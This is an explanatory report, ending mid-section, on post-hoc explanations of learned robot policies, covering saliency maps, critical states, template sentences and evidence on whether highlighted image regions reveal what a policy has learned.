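# Post-hoc explanation of learned robot policies: saliency maps, critical states and template sentences

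## What is a post-hoc explanation of a robot policy?

A post-hoc explanation of a robot policy is a human-readable signal, such as a marked-up camera image or a sentence, extracted from a robot's learned controller without changing the controller. Learning robots usually store what they learn in the weights of a neural network, and nobody can work out a robot's behaviour by reading the weights.

Suppose a robot arm has learned to inspect parts on a conveyor belt, lifting some to a camera and letting others pass. A co-worker at the next station must decide whether to rely on it or keep checking parts by hand. The engineers can give her a success rate, but she cannot work out from it which parts the arm gets wrong. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about cars: a passenger who hears that a car has driven a million miles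 without an accident still does not know which situations it cannot handle. People who trust such a machine too little interfere for no reason, and those who trust it too much may discover this too late to step in. The co-worker could watch the arm, but she would see only how it handles the parts that come down the belt that day.

### Policies and how robots learn them

The rule the arm has learned is its policy, written π, which maps what the robot observes to the action it takes. The state, *s*, is the situation at one moment, including where the part lies, how fast the belt moves and the angle of each joint. A camera captures only some of the state, so a policy that works from images acts on this partial information, called an observation. An action, *a*, is anything the policy can output, such as moving the gripper two centimetres. Some policies return a single action for each state.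 Others return a probability for every available action, and the robot samples from that distribution.

A reward is a number that scores the immediate outcome of an action. An engineer might give the arm one point for each faulty part it catches and subtract a little for each sound part it stops. The return is the sum of rewards over time, usually with later ones counting for less. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the action value, or Q-value, as the return to expect if the robot takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on. If a cracked part is about to leave the arm's reach, lifting it has a much higher action value than waiting. When the belt is empty, all the action values are close together.

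Entropy measures how evenly a policy spreads its probability over the actions in a state: *H* = −Σ π(*a*|*s*) log₂ π(*a*|*s*), summed over the actions. Four actions at 25% each give an entropy of 2 bits, the maximum for four actions. If one action has all the probability, the entropy is zero. Low entropy therefore means the policy strongly favours some action, which may still be the wrong one.

Robots learn policies in two main ways. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries actions, collects rewards and adjusts its policy to increase the return. Many reinforcement learning algorithms also estimate action values, which engineers can keep after training. In imitation learning, people demonstrate the task. In the simplest version, behaviour cloning, engineers collect pairs of states and expert actions and train the network to output the expert's action in each state. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues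 (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, explain why imitation appeals to people who build robots that handle objects. Contact between gripper and object makes the physics abrupt and feedback on success is rare, so reinforcement learning is hard even when someone can write down a suitable reward. Imitation needs no reward, but a cloned policy comes with no action values that could help explain it later.

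A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large policy that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers take a network already trained on images and text and train it further on recorded robot movements; *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) gives RT-2 and OpenVLA as examples. According to *MANGO* (2026), the input at each step consists of camera images, the instruction and readings of the robot's own position, and the output is a short sequence of upcoming actions. The instruction stays the same for the whole task while the images keep changing (*When Does Language Matter?*, 2026), so a supervisor of a VLA may also wonder whether the instruction affects what the robot does. General-purpose learned models are also coming to factories. The start-up Skild AI has announced one for robots on Foxconn's assembly lines in Houston, according to The Indian Express' *Skild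 AI, Nvidia deploy robot brain on Blackwell assembly lines*.

### What counts as post-hoc

Engineers can build a policy out of readable parts from the start. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) calls such approaches pre-hoc. Its examples include behaviour trees, which arrange decisions in a flowchart, and hierarchies that split opening a door into reaching for it, turning the handle and pulling. The co-worker can read such a policy directly and needs no further explanation of it. Saulières counts 54 works of this kind in a survey of more than 250 papers. Some VLAs also contain a readable part. RT-H and π0.5 describe the next motion or subtask in words, and their subsequent actions depend on that description. Because the description is part of the policy's own computation, it is not post-hoc either.

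Another option is to train a second, readable model, often a decision tree, to imitate the network. Saulières lists 34 works that do this. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) notes that the explanation is then the approximate model, not the original policy. Running the tree in place of the network changes the robot's policy. If the factory keeps the network, what the co-worker reads in the tree is true of the robot only where the two models agree.

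A post-hoc explanation leaves the network controlling the arm and extracts a signal from that network or its behaviour. The literature uses the term more loosely. Milani and colleagues call it "post-hoc" to create any additional model that explains an existing one, including a readable copy, whereas Habibian and colleagues place copies in a group of "wrappers" between pre-hoc and post-hoc methods. The boundary is also somewhat blurred, since a sentence summarising when the arm inspects a part simplifies the policy much as a small decision tree would. Still, it is clear enough whether the original network is running on the robot, and that is the difference that matters to a person standing next to the arm.

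### Image regions, states and sentences

A saliency map gives each region of an input image a score, meant to show how much the policy's output depends on that region. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, computed such maps for networks that play video games by blurring a small area of the screen, measuring how much the network's output changed, and repeating this across the image. For the inspection arm, a high score on the crack in a part would reassure the co-worker, while a high score on a label beside it would worry her. Each map covers a single frame, so an hour of work on the belt yields thousands of maps.

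Another kind of explanation shows what the robot does in critical states, where its choice of action strongly affects the outcome, though exact definitions differ. Huang and colleagues argue that in most states of most tasks, the outcome is much the same whichever action the robot takes. For example, a car on an empty highway can speed up or slow down a little without consequence, but it must brake when the vehicle in front brakes hard. Looking at a handful of critical states takes the co-worker far less time than watching hours of video. A passenger can also learn something important about a driving policy from what is missing, for example if its critical states include no red light.

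Template sentences describe the conditions under which a robot takes an action. *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation* (Hayes and Shah, 2017) presented algorithms that compose descriptions of a controller and answer people's queries about it. To answer a query such as "When do you inspect a part?", a program matches it to a template, searches for the states in which the robot inspects a part, and looks for a combination of communicable predicates that fits those states. A communicable predicate is a yes-or-no test on the state paired with a phrase for each answer, such as "the part is within reach" and "the part is out of reach". In the example that Habibian and colleagues use, the answer is that the robot inspects parts of the wrong size or shape.

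Other post-hoc signals include those used in machine teaching, where, for instance, an autonomous car plays videos of itself merging sharply in front of other cars so that the viewer infers that it prefers aggressive driving. An account of a policy does not answer some questions a user may have. In *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, Sakai and Nagai (2021) imagine a user who asks a robot for a cold drink and sees it head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user may want to know what the robot is doing, how it will manage to deliver a cold drink, and why it chose the pantry. They write that making a policy transparent reveals which action the system has learned for which state, and that the only further reason the agent can give is that the action should maximise its cumulative reward. The co-worker can hope to learn when the arm lifts a part and what in the image that depends on,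 but she should not expect to learn the purpose of the action.

In this report, "saliency map" always means scores over the regions of an image, as it does for Greydanus and colleagues and Milani and colleagues. Habibian and colleagues class the selection of critical states under "saliency methods", but selecting states has little in common with scoring an image beyond the idea that something stands out. This report therefore always refers to selected states as "critical states".

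### Faithful, plausible and useful

Suppose the co-worker asks the arm when it inspects a part and gets the answer "when the part is too long". This sounds right to her because long parts are a known fault, but the network is responding to the wide shadow that a long part casts across the belt. The answer is plausible but unfaithful. She can still use it to predict the arm correctly until somebody moves a lamp, because long parts and wide shadows go together under the factory's current lighting.

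*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), which deals with language software, defines plausibility as how convincing an interpretation is to people and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's true reasoning process. For a robot, it is easier to use a more modest definition, in which an explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the policy's behaviour depends on. People can test dependence by intervention, which means deliberately changing the scene, the input or the action and seeing what else changes. For example, an engineer could paint a wide shadow next to a short part and see whether the arm lifts the part. Ideally, she would test this in closed loop, where each action changes what the camera sees next, because a small change in the output on one stored frame may not alter how the task ends.

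The 2020 paper's example of plausibility without faithfulness is a separate text generator trained on explanations written by people. It learns what a good explanation sounds like, but nothing guarantees that its output reflects the model it is supposed to explain. Milani and colleagues find the same practice in reinforcement learning, where systems learn from pairs of actions and human explanations, and warn that the results may increase trust without any grounding in how the agent decides. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. Sakai and Nagai consider a program that diagnoses influenza from a scraped knee. If the scrape was an important basis for the diagnosis, reporting it is faithful but unconvincing. That is no reason to replace the report with a more convincing one, because the faithful report shows the patient that the program is broken.

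An explanation is useful if it helps a person do something, such as predict the robot's next action or take over at the right moment. An unfaithful explanation can be useful, as the sentence about long parts was for a time. A faithful one can also fail to help. Sakai and Nagai note that a robot that accurately explained every action would give its user far more information than anyone could take in. Milani and colleagues separate an explanation's fidelity to the model from its relevance to a particular audience and from the mental effort it demands, and they concede that relevance and effort are hard to measure.

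Plausibility and faithfulness also need different tests. Plausibility depends on the user's knowledge and biases, and *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) notes that user studies can assess it but cannot assess faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes tests of faithfulness for language models as proxies that rest on different assumptions and whose conclusions vary between tasks and models, and it treats the problem as open. Intervening on a physical scene is more direct than most of these proxies, but it covers only the changes that somebody thought to make.

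### What access each method needs

A factory that buys its robot from a supplier may not be able to inspect the network, which limits the explanations the factory can produce.

| Signal | How people compute it | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Take the derivative of the output with respect to each pixel | Gradients, hence the network's internals |
| Saliency map | Blur or mask parts of the image and compare outputs | Outputs for edited images |
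| Critical states | Look for states with low entropy | Outputs in the form of action probabilities |
| Critical states | Compare the action values within a state | A value function |
| Critical states | Disturb the actions and see whether the task fails | A simulator or a real robot for many runs, and a success signal |
| Template sentences | Match predicates to the states in which the policy takes an action | Records of states and actions, and predicates that people have written |

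"Outputs" can mean the raw scores that the network computes for each action, the probabilities it turns them into, or the action it chooses. Greydanus and colleagues compared the raw scores because these gave sharper maps than the probabilities did. A supplier that passes on only the chosen action provides neither the scores nor the probabilities. Comparison is easier when a policy outputs movements as numbers, since anyone can measure the distance between two movements. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) does this with the VLA π0.5, comparing the actions the model predicts for the original image and for partly blurred versions.

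Huang and colleagues' method for finding critical states requires only the output of the policy or of the action-value function, so they describe it as suitable for black-box policies. But a buyer may never receive the action-value function, and a cloned policy never had one. The policy's entropy can be used instead, but they found it less reliable in practice, because a policy trained to keep its entropy high may exploit quirks of the environment to do so. Ciftci and colleagues estimate the missing values for imitation policies. They freeze the policy, train a second network to push its actions slightly off course, with success or failure at the task as the only signal, and estimate values from those runs. This takes a great many runs, which are easiest to do in a simulator, although they also tried the method on real hardware.

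Template sentences require little from the network but take a lot of human work. Someone has to write the predicates, and Greydanus and colleagues consider hand-made descriptions of the state impractical for systems that learn directly from pixels. For a camera-guided arm, an engineer would first have to build a detector to determine whether a part in the image is too long, and any mistake in the detector would carry over into the sentence.

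## How does a saliency map find the parts of an image that a policy responds to?

Most methods score a region of an image by changing it and measuring how much the policy's output changes. The edit may be as small as brightening one pixel slightly or as large as painting an object out of the scene. Methods based on attention weights leave the image unchanged and use values from inside the network. These methods can produce very different maps of the same frame, so a bright patch over a crack means little to the co-worker until she knows which method produced it.

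### The gradient of the output

A gradient measures how fast an output changes when an input changes slightly. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) compute the gradient of the value of the policy's chosen action. They treat the image *s* as a list of pixel values and approximate the network near the current image by a linear function, *Q*(*s*, *a*) ≈ *w*ᵀ*s* + *b*. The list *w* = ∂*Q*(*s*, *a*)/∂*s* holds one derivative for each pixel, and pixels with large derivatives are salient. If a policy has several outputs, the derivatives form a table called the Jacobian. These maps take little compute because one backward pass through the network gives the derivatives of an output with respect to every pixel.

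Gradient-based saliency maps are also hard to interpret. Greydanus and colleagues point out that changing an image along the gradient tends to make it less realistic, so a bright pixel may not correspond to any change that could happen in front of the camera.

A gradient can also be close to zero for an input that strongly affects the output. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives an example where the output is 1 − e^(−5*x*). Raising *x* from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the gradient at *x* = 1 is only 0.034 because the output has levelled off. If *x* were the visibility of a crack, a gradient map would show an obvious crack as almost dark. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one, which in this case recovers the full 0.993.

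Another variant works on a coarser scale, using a convolutional network's feature maps, which are grids recording where in the image the network has detected some pattern. Saulières describes a method, since applied to policies, that weights each feature map by its importance, adds the weighted maps together and discards negative values. The method works without redesigning or retraining the network.

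### Blurring one region at a time

Greydanus and colleagues avoid unrealistic nudges by choosing the change themselves. Let *I* be the sequence of frames up to the present, and pick a location (*i*, *j*) in the newest frame. *I*′ is the same sequence with the newest frame blurred around (*i*, *j*) and all earlier frames left as they were. The saliency of the location is

*S* = ½‖π(*I*) − π(*I*′)‖²

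Here π stands for the network's raw action scores, not the probabilities, and the double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences. If blurring the location changes none of the scores, *S* is zero.

The blur mixes the original frame with a copy that has Gaussian blur all over. A mask sets the mixture at each pixel, using the blurred copy at (*i*, *j*) and fading smoothly back to the original further away. Earlier work on image classifiers covered regions with a grey square, but the square adds a colour and four edges that were not in the picture, and the network may respond to those. A blur mostly removes detail. In the video game Pong, for example, it gives the policy less precise information about where the ball is.

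The frames in these experiments measured 80 by 80 pixels. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction and enlarged the result, so each frame needed 256 blurred copies instead of 6,400. They made a separate map for the network's estimate of future reward, *V*, using ½(*V*(*I*) − *V*(*I*′))². They found that the regions affecting this estimate were generally very different from those affecting the network's choice of action.

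They also ran a test where they already knew the answer. They trained networks to copy an expert player and added "hint pixels" to the top of the screen that encoded the expert's most likely action. Control networks saw random values there. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of network apart by watching them play, but the saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. So blurring can locate a region that a policy relies on heavily, but this test doesn't show that a map can explain the strategy behind the behaviour. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) concluded from their tests in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that saliency maps are better suited to exploring than to explaining.

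The definition of *I*′ matters when a policy has a memory, as these policies did. In Pong, while the ball was approaching, the map highlighted almost nothing except the policy's own paddle. Greydanus and colleagues attributed this to the ball's predictable path. Since *I*′ keeps all earlier frames intact, the lack of a highlight on the ball means only that the policy does not need the ball in the newest frame. It may still depend on the ball in earlier frames.

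### Masking whole objects

People think in terms of objects, and a cloud of bright pixels may cover parts of several. Iyer and colleagues therefore detect the objects in the frame and paint over one at a time with the background colour, giving an altered image *s*ₒ. The object's score is

*w* = *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *Q*(*s*ₒ, *a*)

Unlike the blur score, *w* has a sign. A positive value means that the action is worth more with the object present, and a negative value means that it is worth more with the object removed. In Ms. Pac-Man, where the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts, the sign separates things to collect from things to avoid. The method reportedly needs two runs of the network per object, which is practical because a frame rarely contains many objects.

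To find the objects, they used template matching, which slides a small reference picture across the frame and looks for a close fit. An object map can score only objects that have a template. If the inspection arm responds to the wide shadow of a long part, and there is no template for shadows, the map will never highlight the shadow. It might highlight the part instead, if the software paints out the part and its shadow together. Pixel and blur maps don't need templates, but the co-worker has to decide what a bright patch represents.

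### Regions that matter to some other action

A saliency map that scores regions only by how much the output changes can highlight regions that have little to do with the action a person wants explained. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to trap Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the trap, but removing it makes every move worse, so the methods of Greydanus and Iyer both mark it as salient. Removing one black pawn doesn't change the value of the bishop's move but makes a different bishop move more attractive. This shifts the policy's probabilities, so the blur-style score marks the pawn as well.

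Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), is meant to filter out both. It begins by converting the action values into shares that add up to one. The share of the chosen action *â* is *P*(*s*, *â*) = e^*Q*(*s*, *â*) / Σ e^*Q*(*s*, *a*), with the sum taken over all available actions. The program then hides a feature, giving an altered state *s*′, and computes the loss in that share:

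Δ*p* = *P*(*s*, *â*) − *P*(*s*′, *â*)

Puri and colleagues call this specificity. If hiding the queen lowers the value of every move by the same amount, the shares stay the same and Δ*p* is zero.

For relevance, the program sets the chosen action aside and computes the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, before and after hiding the feature. *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much these two sets of shares differ and is zero when they are identical. The method turns it into a similarity *K* between 0 and 1 and combines this with Δ*p* in a harmonic mean, which is low whenever either of its ingredients is low:

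*K* = 1 / (1 + *D*_KL)

*S* = 2*K*Δ*p* / (*K* + Δ*p*)

The formula is meant for features whose removal makes the chosen action less attractive, so that Δ*p* is positive.

Suppose the inspection arm can lift a part, wait, or push it into a scrap chute, with action values of 2, 1 and 0. The arm lifts the part. An engineer hides three things one at a time: the crack in the part, the queue of parts further up the belt, and a red lamp that shows the scrap chute is blocked.

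| Hidden region | New values (lift, wait, push) | ½ × squared change in all values | Change in value of lifting | SARFA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crack | 0, 1, 0 | 2.0 | 2 | 0.62 |
| Queue of parts | 1, 0, −1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Red lamp | 2, 1, 3 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.48 |

The plain difference ranks the lamp highest and gives the queue nearly as much weight as the crack. The object score ignores the lamp but still flags the queue. SARFA ranks the crack first and removes the queue altogether. It only lowers the lamp's score, because *K* falls from 1 to 0.55 but Δ*p* is 0.42, close to the crack's 0.45.

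The reduction for the lamp is questionable. With the lamp hidden, pushing has the highest value, so the arm would push the part instead of lifting it. If the co-worker asks why the arm lifted the part instead of scrapping it, the lamp is a good answer. The relevance term suits someone who wants to know what makes lifting worthwhile, but it hides part of the answer from someone who wants to know everything the choice depends on.

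Puri and colleagues tested their SARFA maps on forty chess players, who each received fifteen puzzles. The players solved 57% of the puzzles without a map and 72% with SARFA maps, but only 41% with maps made by Greydanus's method and 25% with maps made by Iyer's. The result shows that SARFA points people to the pieces they need to find the move. It is weaker evidence about how Stockfish found the move, since a map could help by matching what good players consider important. SARFA also needs a finite list of actions with a value for each, which many robot policies do not have.

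### Training a network to draw the mask

Another approach is to train a second network to produce the map directly from the image. *Self-Supervised Discovering of Interpretable Features for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) set two aims for this network. The policy should behave the same when given only the highlighted region, and that region should be as small as possible. The policy stays fixed while the second network is trained.

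VisionMask, which *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2025) introduced, adds a contrast between actions. For every available action, the explainer draws a mask with values between 0 and 1. The software applies each mask to the image, fills the hidden areas with background, and runs the policy on the result. The training then adjusts the explainer according to three penalties:

- The mask for the chosen action should lead the policy to that action, and the masks for other actions should lead it away.
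- If the policy sees only what the chosen action's mask leaves out, it should have no preference among the actions.
- The mask should cover few pixels, since otherwise the explainer could simply keep the whole image.

The VisionMask paper argues that methods such as Greydanus's and SARFA miss the joint effect of several regions because they change one small region at a time. Its main test was to keep only the highlighted parts of the image and count how often the policy still chose the same action. In Super Mario Bros, this happened 95.9% of the time with VisionMask and 16.9% with either of the older methods. The results were much closer in a simulator of motorway driving, at 98.1% for VisionMask, 97.6% for SARFA and 92.7% for Greydanus's method.

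The comparison favours VisionMask somewhat, because its training optimises nearly the same thing that the test measures, while nobody designed blur scores to serve as masks. A high result shows that the pixels inside the mask are enough to produce the action, but the policy may not rely on just those pixels when it sees the full image. Each policy needs its own explainer, and training it requires gradients from the policy, although the finished explainer needs only the image and the action.

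### Reading attention weights

Most VLAs are transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and represent each patch, each piece of the instruction and each upcoming action by a list of numbers called a token. In an attention layer, every token collects information from other tokens, and attention weights determine how much it takes from each. According to *ATA* (2026), the network computes these weights by comparing a token's "query" with the "keys" of the others and scaling the similarities so that they add up to one. The layer does this several times in parallel, and each parallel computation is called a head. To get a heat map, *ATA* takes the weights that link the last token to the image patches and averages them over the heads.

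The policy already computes these attention weights for every action, and the image needs no editing. But a transformer has many layers and heads, and researchers combine their weights into one map in different ways. *SLIM-0.5B* (2026) uses only layer 15 and takes the maximum over the action tokens. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) averages over heads, layers, 16 action tokens and the ten steps in which the policy refines its action. It then subtracts the average map of 100 reference frames, drops negative values, clips the strongest ones and brightens the faint ones. If a policy puts heavy weight on the gripper in every frame, the subtraction removes the gripper from the map.

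Attention carries some information about behaviour. *DTP* (2026) reports that three VLAs put more attention on irrelevant regions in failed episodes than in successful ones. This is a correlation, and failure may partly cause the attention to irrelevant regions, since a robot that has already missed its target sees an unfamiliar scene.

Attention weights can also fail to show how an image influences an action. In *VLA-Trace*, Shi, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied π0.5 and OpenVLA on simulated household tasks. In OpenVLA, the patch with the most attention lay on the robot or a relevant object 96% of the time. When they blocked attention from the action tokens to the image patches, π0.5's success rate on one set of tasks fell from 98.5% to zero, but OpenVLA's fell only from 75.5% to 44%. OpenVLA processes the image and the instruction together before it generates an action, so the instruction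 tokens can already contain information from the image, which a heat map of attention from action tokens to image patches doesn't show.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, found that a policy's dependence on an object can change with little change in its attention. Their method alters the computations in the late layers of π0.5 without retraining it. They hid the target object and measured how much this changed the numbers from which the model computes its action. In layer 18, the relative change was 0.056 in the original model and 0.087 in the altered one, about 55% more. Hiding equally large areas elsewhere had a smaller effect in both models, so the effect of hiding the object was not due only to damage to the image. Yet the two models' attention maps looked alike, and the share of attention on the object barely differed. *SLIM-0.5B* accordingly presents its heat maps as a qualitative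 diagnostic, without making causal claims for them.

Masking can test whether the areas highlighted by an attention map affect a policy's output. In *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention*, Kim and Canny (2017) built attention into a steering network, so their method was not purely post-hoc. They grouped the bright areas of each map into blobs, masked one blob at a time and kept only those that affected the steering. On two driving datasets, 62% and 58% of the blobs were spurious. They expected spurious blobs because attention has to pass on anything that might be important, such as bushes where road signs often stand, before later layers determine whether it is used.

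### Steering angles and sequences of movements

Many robots output numbers instead of choosing from a list of actions. The driving network PilotNet outputs a steering angle, and *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car* (2017) presented a way to highlight the parts of the road image that matter most for that angle. For a single number *u*, the blur score becomes ½(*u* − *u*′)², and a gradient can be used unchanged. SARFA and VisionMask are harder to adapt because both compare the chosen action with a finite set of alternatives.

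A policy for a robot arm outputs several numbers at once, usually in different units. A displacement of 10 cm, measured in metres, adds 0.01 to the squared distance between two commands, while a rotation of half a radian adds 0.25. The displacement may still matter more, for example if it knocks a part off the belt, so engineers have to decide how to scale the numbers, and their choice affects which regions the map highlights. Some policies also start from random noise each time they generate a movement. The two runs being compared must then use the same noise, or the outputs will differ even when the images are identical.

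A vision-language-action model outputs a whole sequence of movements at once, so Zhao and colleagues reduce the sequence to one number before taking the gradient. They average the movements into a vector *u*, hold its direction fixed, and compute how strongly each pixel affects the length of *u* along that direction. On a benchmark with five kinds of altered scenes and instructions, they found that more of the gradient fell on the target object after they changed the model.

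The reduction loses some information. If the arm raises a part to the camera and lowers it again within one sequence, the two movements largely cancel in the average. Because the direction is fixed, a pixel that only affects movement at right angles to the arm's planned path gets a score of zero. Computing a separate map for each movement would avoid the cancelling but give the co-worker many more maps to look at.

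### Two lane markings, one blank map

Changing one region at a time can miss regions that the policy responds to when any one of them is enough to produce the same output. For example, a network might receive a signal of strength 1 from the left lane marking and another of strength 1 from the right, and output the larger of the two as its steering command. Removing either marking alone leaves the output at 1, so the saliency map highlights neither, even though removing both would change the steering.

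| Image | Left signal | Right signal | Output | *S* = ½(change)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| Left marking hidden | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right marking hidden | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both hidden | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

The network's output depends only on the two road markings, so it would fail on a stretch of road where both have worn away. But a map made by hiding one marking at a time is blank, because the output doesn't change while the other marking is visible. A supervisor who saw this map might wrongly conclude that the network ignores the markings.

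Gradients can also miss a marking that the policy responds to. If the left signal is slightly stronger, the output's derivative is 1 with respect to the left signal and 0 with respect to the right, so the map shows only the left marking. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017) describes a similar network whose output stops rising once the sum of its two inputs reaches 1. When both inputs equal 1, setting either one to zero does not change the output, and both gradients are also zero.

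Hiding more at once helps if the hidden area includes both markings. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) notes that results depend strongly on how many features one removes together. There are too many combinations to try them all, since even the 256 locations in a Greydanus map form 32,640 pairs. Random masks are a compromise. If each marking is hidden half the time, independently of the other, the average score is 0.25 in the trials where the left one is hidden and 0 in those where it is visible. The same holds for the right marking, so both show up. The Interventional Significance Score in *Embodied Interpretability* averages over random blur masks in this way.

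Methods that look for the smallest sufficient region tend to make a different error. They leave out one marking because the other is enough to keep the output at 1. *Do Explanations Explain?* (2022) tested an image classifier on pictures with two patches, either of which was sufficient for the prediction, and found that a method of this type usually selected only one. VisionMask's second penalty partly guards against this. If the mask keeps only the left marking, the right one remains in the leftover image and still determines the output, which the training penalises. Including both markings removes that penalty but makes the mask larger, so the map that the supervisor sees depends on how heavily the engineers penalised size.

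## Does a highlighted region show what the policy has learned?

At best, a highlighted region shows that the policy's output changes when those pixels change, but people usually infer far more. If the crack in a part is highlighted just before the arm lifts the part, the co-worker will probably conclude that the arm has learned to recognise cracks. But an arm that responds to any dark line, or to anything in that corner of the image, could produce the same map. To find out which of these the arm responds to, she would have to see what it does with other parts.

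### How researchers read the maps

Atrey and colleagues surveyed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain policies that play video games. Of the 90 papers they reviewed, 11 made a total of 46 claims about a policy's behaviour based on such maps. Every claim treated the bright areas as the policy's focus. Forty (87%) also proposed what the policy had learned, by inferring something that could have produced both the map and the behaviour. Only three came with further experimental evidence.

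Some of these explanations would be hard to test. One paper studied a racing game in which the player has to overtake a set number of cars. When 13 cars remained, the highlighted region moved from the road to the counter, and the paper concluded that "the agent celebrates in advance". It is unclear what observation could disprove this. A researcher could test the more modest claim that the policy drives differently when the counter is low by changing the counter and keeping the traffic the same.

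Atrey and colleagues recommend putting every claim into a fixed form so that an experiment can prove it wrong:

*X* is salient ⟹ the policy has learned *R*, resulting in behaviour *B*

Here *X* is a set of things in the scene, *R* is what the network has supposedly learned to represent, and *B* is what the policy does over many frames. For the inspection arm, the claim might be that the crack is salient, so the arm has learned to detect cracks and therefore lifts cracked parts. If that is true, the arm should also lift a part with a crack at the other end, and it should let a sound part pass even if the part has a pencil line in the same place as the original crack.

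### Editing pixels and changing the scene

The edits that produce most saliency maps cannot check these predictions. Blurring the ball in a frame of Pong leaves the ball where it was in the game and produces a picture the game would never draw. The network did not see such pictures in training, so its output for them may mean little. The same pixels can also fit several concepts. A dark line on a part could be a crack or a hair on the lens, and blurring it changes the image in the same way in both cases.

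Atrey and colleagues call this kind of edit a distortion. They instead change the state of the game and let the game draw the new picture, using ToyBox, a set of rewritten Atari games in which experimenters can set the position of every object. Some changes of state preserve the concept in question. For instance, a Breakout wall with a hole in it still has a hole when mirrored. Other changes are "fat-handed", meaning they alter something relevant by accident. If an engineer moves a cracked part down the belt to test whether the crack's position matters, she may also move the part out of the arm's reach.

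### The tunnel in Breakout

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. A ball that gets through a gap, or tunnel, can destroy many bricks from above. Researchers have often said that policies learn to aim at tunnels, and the tunnel was bright in one of the saliency maps that Atrey and colleagues made.

They shifted the wall sideways. If the policy had learned to aim at tunnels, they reasoned, the tunnel should be about as bright in its new position. It became dimmer when they moved it left and brighter when they moved it right. Because the paddle was on the right, they also tried moving the ball and paddle to the far left and, in a separate test, mirroring the ball, paddle and wall together. The brightness still did not follow the tunnel, and they concluded that brightness depended heavily on location.

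This is good evidence against the claim that the policy aims at tunnels wherever they are, but the policy may still aim at tunnels in one place. The game is deterministic, so a policy that plays in much the same way each time may nearly always dig its tunnel on the same side. It could have learned to aim at tunnels only on that side, or to send the ball to that spot regardless of what is there. Moving the tunnel can't distinguish between these possibilities, but filling it in and watching where the ball goes next could. Knowing that a policy has learned something this narrow would still be useful. For example, a co-worker who knows that a robot arm detects cracks only at the near end of a part can check the far end herself.

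The test also makes the questionable assumption that a policy which has learned a concept will produce similar saliency wherever the concept appears. Saliency measures how much the output depends on a region in one state, and this can change while what the policy has learned stays the same. For example, two cracks in one part can both stay dark on the map for the same reason as the two lane markings. A policy that aims at tunnels might not respond to the tunnel while the ball is too far from the paddle to steer. The claim was about aiming, so the ball's direction would have been a better measure than the tunnel's brightness on the map.

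### The score and the enemies in Amidar

Amidar is a maze game similar to Pac-Man. The maps often highlighted the displayed score as strongly as the player's figure, which suggested that the policy used the score to track its position along a memorised route. Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways. They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replaced it with a random number just as often, froze it for the whole game, or started it at 3,000 and counted down. They averaged the results over 50 runs of 1,000 steps.

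The policy earned less reward under all four changes, usually because it died early, and the size of the loss varied. But the brightness of the score followed almost the same course as in the unaltered game. For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274, the highest of which accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation. The paper's text describes all but one of the correlations as insignificant, while its full results give p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. This discrepancy matters little, because successive moments of a game are not independent observations and the correlations are weak anyway.

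As the map indicated, the policy depended on the score, since it played worse when the digits changed. But a viewer could not tell from the map how the policy used the score or which changes would hurt its play most.

The third claim concerned enemies, which seemed brighter when close to the player. This suggested that the policy had learned to spot nearby enemies and avoid them. Atrey and colleagues measured distance and brightness over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved enemies closer or further away. After these moves, the correlations in the object maps ranged from −0.063 to 0.039 for the five enemies, and none was distinguishable from zero.

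In the blur maps, all five enemies were brighter when they were closer during normal play, with correlations between −0.19 and −0.32, so the viewer's impression was accurate as a description. The paper nevertheless reports no correlation for these maps either. After the experimenters moved the enemies, a weak relationship remained for one enemy (−0.126) and none was detectable for the other four, for which they had less data. Distance itself therefore seems to have little effect on brightness. The pattern may come from something else that tends to accompany a nearby enemy in normal play, such as the player's location in the maze.

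Milani and colleagues cite this work when they call saliency insufficient for explaining reinforcement learning because people draw highly subjective conclusions from it. The conclusions do seem subjective, even though the scores in a map are not, because inferring "the policy aims at tunnels" from bright pixels depends on what the viewer already expects.

### Maps of networks with random weights

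Some saliency methods produce nearly the same map whether or not the network has learned anything. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers in steps, from the output layer back towards the input, and made a new map after each step. A map that depends on what the network has learned should change drastically as the weights are replaced.

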